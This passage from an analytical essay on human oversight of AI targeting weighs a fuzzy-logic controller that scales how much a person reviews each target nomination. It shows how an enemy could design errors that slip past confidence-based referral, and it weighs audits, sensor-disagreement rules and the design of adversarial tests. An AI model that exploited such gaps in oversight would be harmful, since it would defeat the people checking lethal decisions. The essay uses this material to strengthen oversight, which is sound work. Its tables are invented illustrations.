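The controller uses *fuzzy logic*, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Nine rules cover the possible combinations of low, moderate and high for risk tolerance and confidence. Four apply here, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

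Each rule sets human involvement at minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1). The controller then sets oversight to minimum if the final figure is below 0.25, maximum if it is above 0.75 and moderate in between. The paper does not work out the final figure, but if the four rules gave 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the average would be 0.5, which means moderate oversight.

- *Maximum*: a person verifies the result of every step, from detecting the target to choosing a weapon and checking the risk to friendly forces and civilians.
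- *Moderate*: software does these steps, but a person inspects the result if the classifier's confidence or the risk assessment misses a strict threshold.
- *Minimum*: software does all of these steps without a person's check.

A person must give the final authorisation in every case. Lowrance and colleagues also want analysts to spot-check sensor data for targets the software has missed.

The paper describes the controller's design but reports no tests, listing experiments as future work, so it gives no evidence on whether the controller saves time or prevents mistakes.

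Its main weakness is that it relies on the classifier's confidence score, which the paper treats as the probability that the target is there. But the Air Force's experimental program gave high confidence scores and was usually wrong. An enemy can seek out such errors. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are false, and refers those with low scores to reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the false ones they see. Assume that 100 of the 900 real targets also have low scores.

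| | Ordinary errors | Errors designed by an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| False targets with low confidence | 80 | 10 |
| All targets referred to reviewers | 180 | 110 |
| False targets that reviewers stop | 64 | 8 |
| False targets that reach final authorisation | 36 | 92 |

In this invented example, checking all 1,000 targets at five minutes each would take 83 hours, while checking only the 180 doubtful ones takes 15. But when an enemy designs the errors, equally skilled reviewers stop only 8 false targets instead of 64. They also have less to do, which could easily make the software seem to be working well.

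The officer who gives final authorisation could still catch the other 92. But she sees them after they have passed every automated step, with a high score and a recommended weapon. Lowrance and colleagues argue that a commander can accept less checking earlier because a person makes the final decision. That is reasonable only if that person has the time and evidence to check the target from scratch. Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, doubted that people would always have time to look at the evidence, even if the system kept it.

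Referral also requires a working link, which a jammed drone does not have.

### Audits and disagreements

Random audits would send some high-confidence targets for a full check regardless of their score. If auditors check a share *a* of these targets and catch a share *c* of the false ones they check, the chance of finding at least one of *k* false targets is:

*1 − (1 − a × c)ᵏ*

With a 10 per cent audit and an 80 per cent catch rate, the chance of catching at least one false target is 8 per cent if there is only one, 81 per cent if there are 20 and almost 100 per cent for the 90 high-confidence ones in the table. The audits would take about seven hours and stop about seven of the 90. They are therefore good at revealing that an enemy has found a weakness, but they give little protection to any particular truck. The commander has to act on the first discovery, for example by returning to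 full checks for that kind of target.

Another remedy is to refer a target whenever two sensors disagree, however high the score. If a camera and a radar each misidentify 5 per cent of objects, and do so independently, they will disagree about 95 of every 1,000 objects and both be wrong about two or three. The rule catches a pattern that fools only the camera. It fails against a decoy that fools both sensors, and an enemy could jam the radar so that the camera's result has nothing to be compared with. The rule should therefore also refer a target when either sensor's reading is missing.

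The Army has also tried using one AI to check another. Osborn (2025) reports that US Army Pacific has worked on AI agents that help verify whether something is friend or foe. Colonel John Harvey, who described the work, said people would have to keep training and maintaining the agents. A second program, like a human reviewer, adds little if it relies on the same data as the first.

A commander could also choose which targets to refer to a person based on what is near them. Lowrance and colleagues say their controller could take in more information, including the likelihood of harm to civilians or friendly troops. A rule that refers every target close to homes would work even if the classifier gave a target a score of 0.99, provided that the map of homes is up to date.

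### A fair test of machines against people

Supporters of automation can reply that it would be unfair to require proof of reliability only for machines, because people have no guaranteed error rate either. No formula shows how much data can be altered before a tired officer misjudges it, and NATO pilots have bombed decoy guns made of logs.

The little direct evidence available suggests that people still label altered pictures more accurately than models do. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people label about 90 per cent of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 74 per cent for their best model. Most of the human errors were on pictures the attack had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. But sorting tiny pictures of frogs and trucks is very different from approving an air strike, so the study does not show whether people or models would do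 better in a war.

To settle that, testers would have to compare a machine alone with a person using the same machine, under attack. Testing both under normal conditions is not enough. *White paper* (2026), a paper on adapting civilian research for defence, warns that such tests provide no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is present. A convincing test would need several features:

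- Both sides get the same targets, sensors and deadlines, and the reviewers have the independent sources they would have in a real operation.
- A separate team attacks each side. It knows the defences, can change its methods after each round, and uses decoys, jamming and false data as well as altered pictures.
- Testers count wrong attacks, lost real targets and delays, and decide beforehand how much each one matters.
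- They report the results separately for each kind of deception.

The last condition matters because an average can hide the weakness that an enemy would use. Here are some invented rates of wrong attacks:

| Situation | Share of trials | Machine alone | Person with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 90% | 1% | 3% |
| Roof pattern | 8% | 2% | 4% |
| New kind of decoy | 2% | 40% | 15% |
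| Average | | 1.9% | 3.3% |

The machine does better on average, but an enemy who saw these results would use the new decoy every time. Performance under attack should therefore be judged by comparing the machine and the person, each facing the deception that works best on them. By that measure the machine does worse, with an error rate of 40 per cent against the person's 15 per cent.

The test would also have to be large. If the true rates of wrong attacks were 4 per cent for the machine and 6 per cent for the person, testers would need roughly 1,900 false targets for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. SABER's exercises already compare performance with and without an attack, so DARPA could add a group of human reviewers. Testers could sensibly start with missile defence at sea, where the case for automatic fire is already strong. If the machine did better, the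 result would apply only to that ship's sensors and the attacks in the test, and the navy would have to repeat the test after a major software update.
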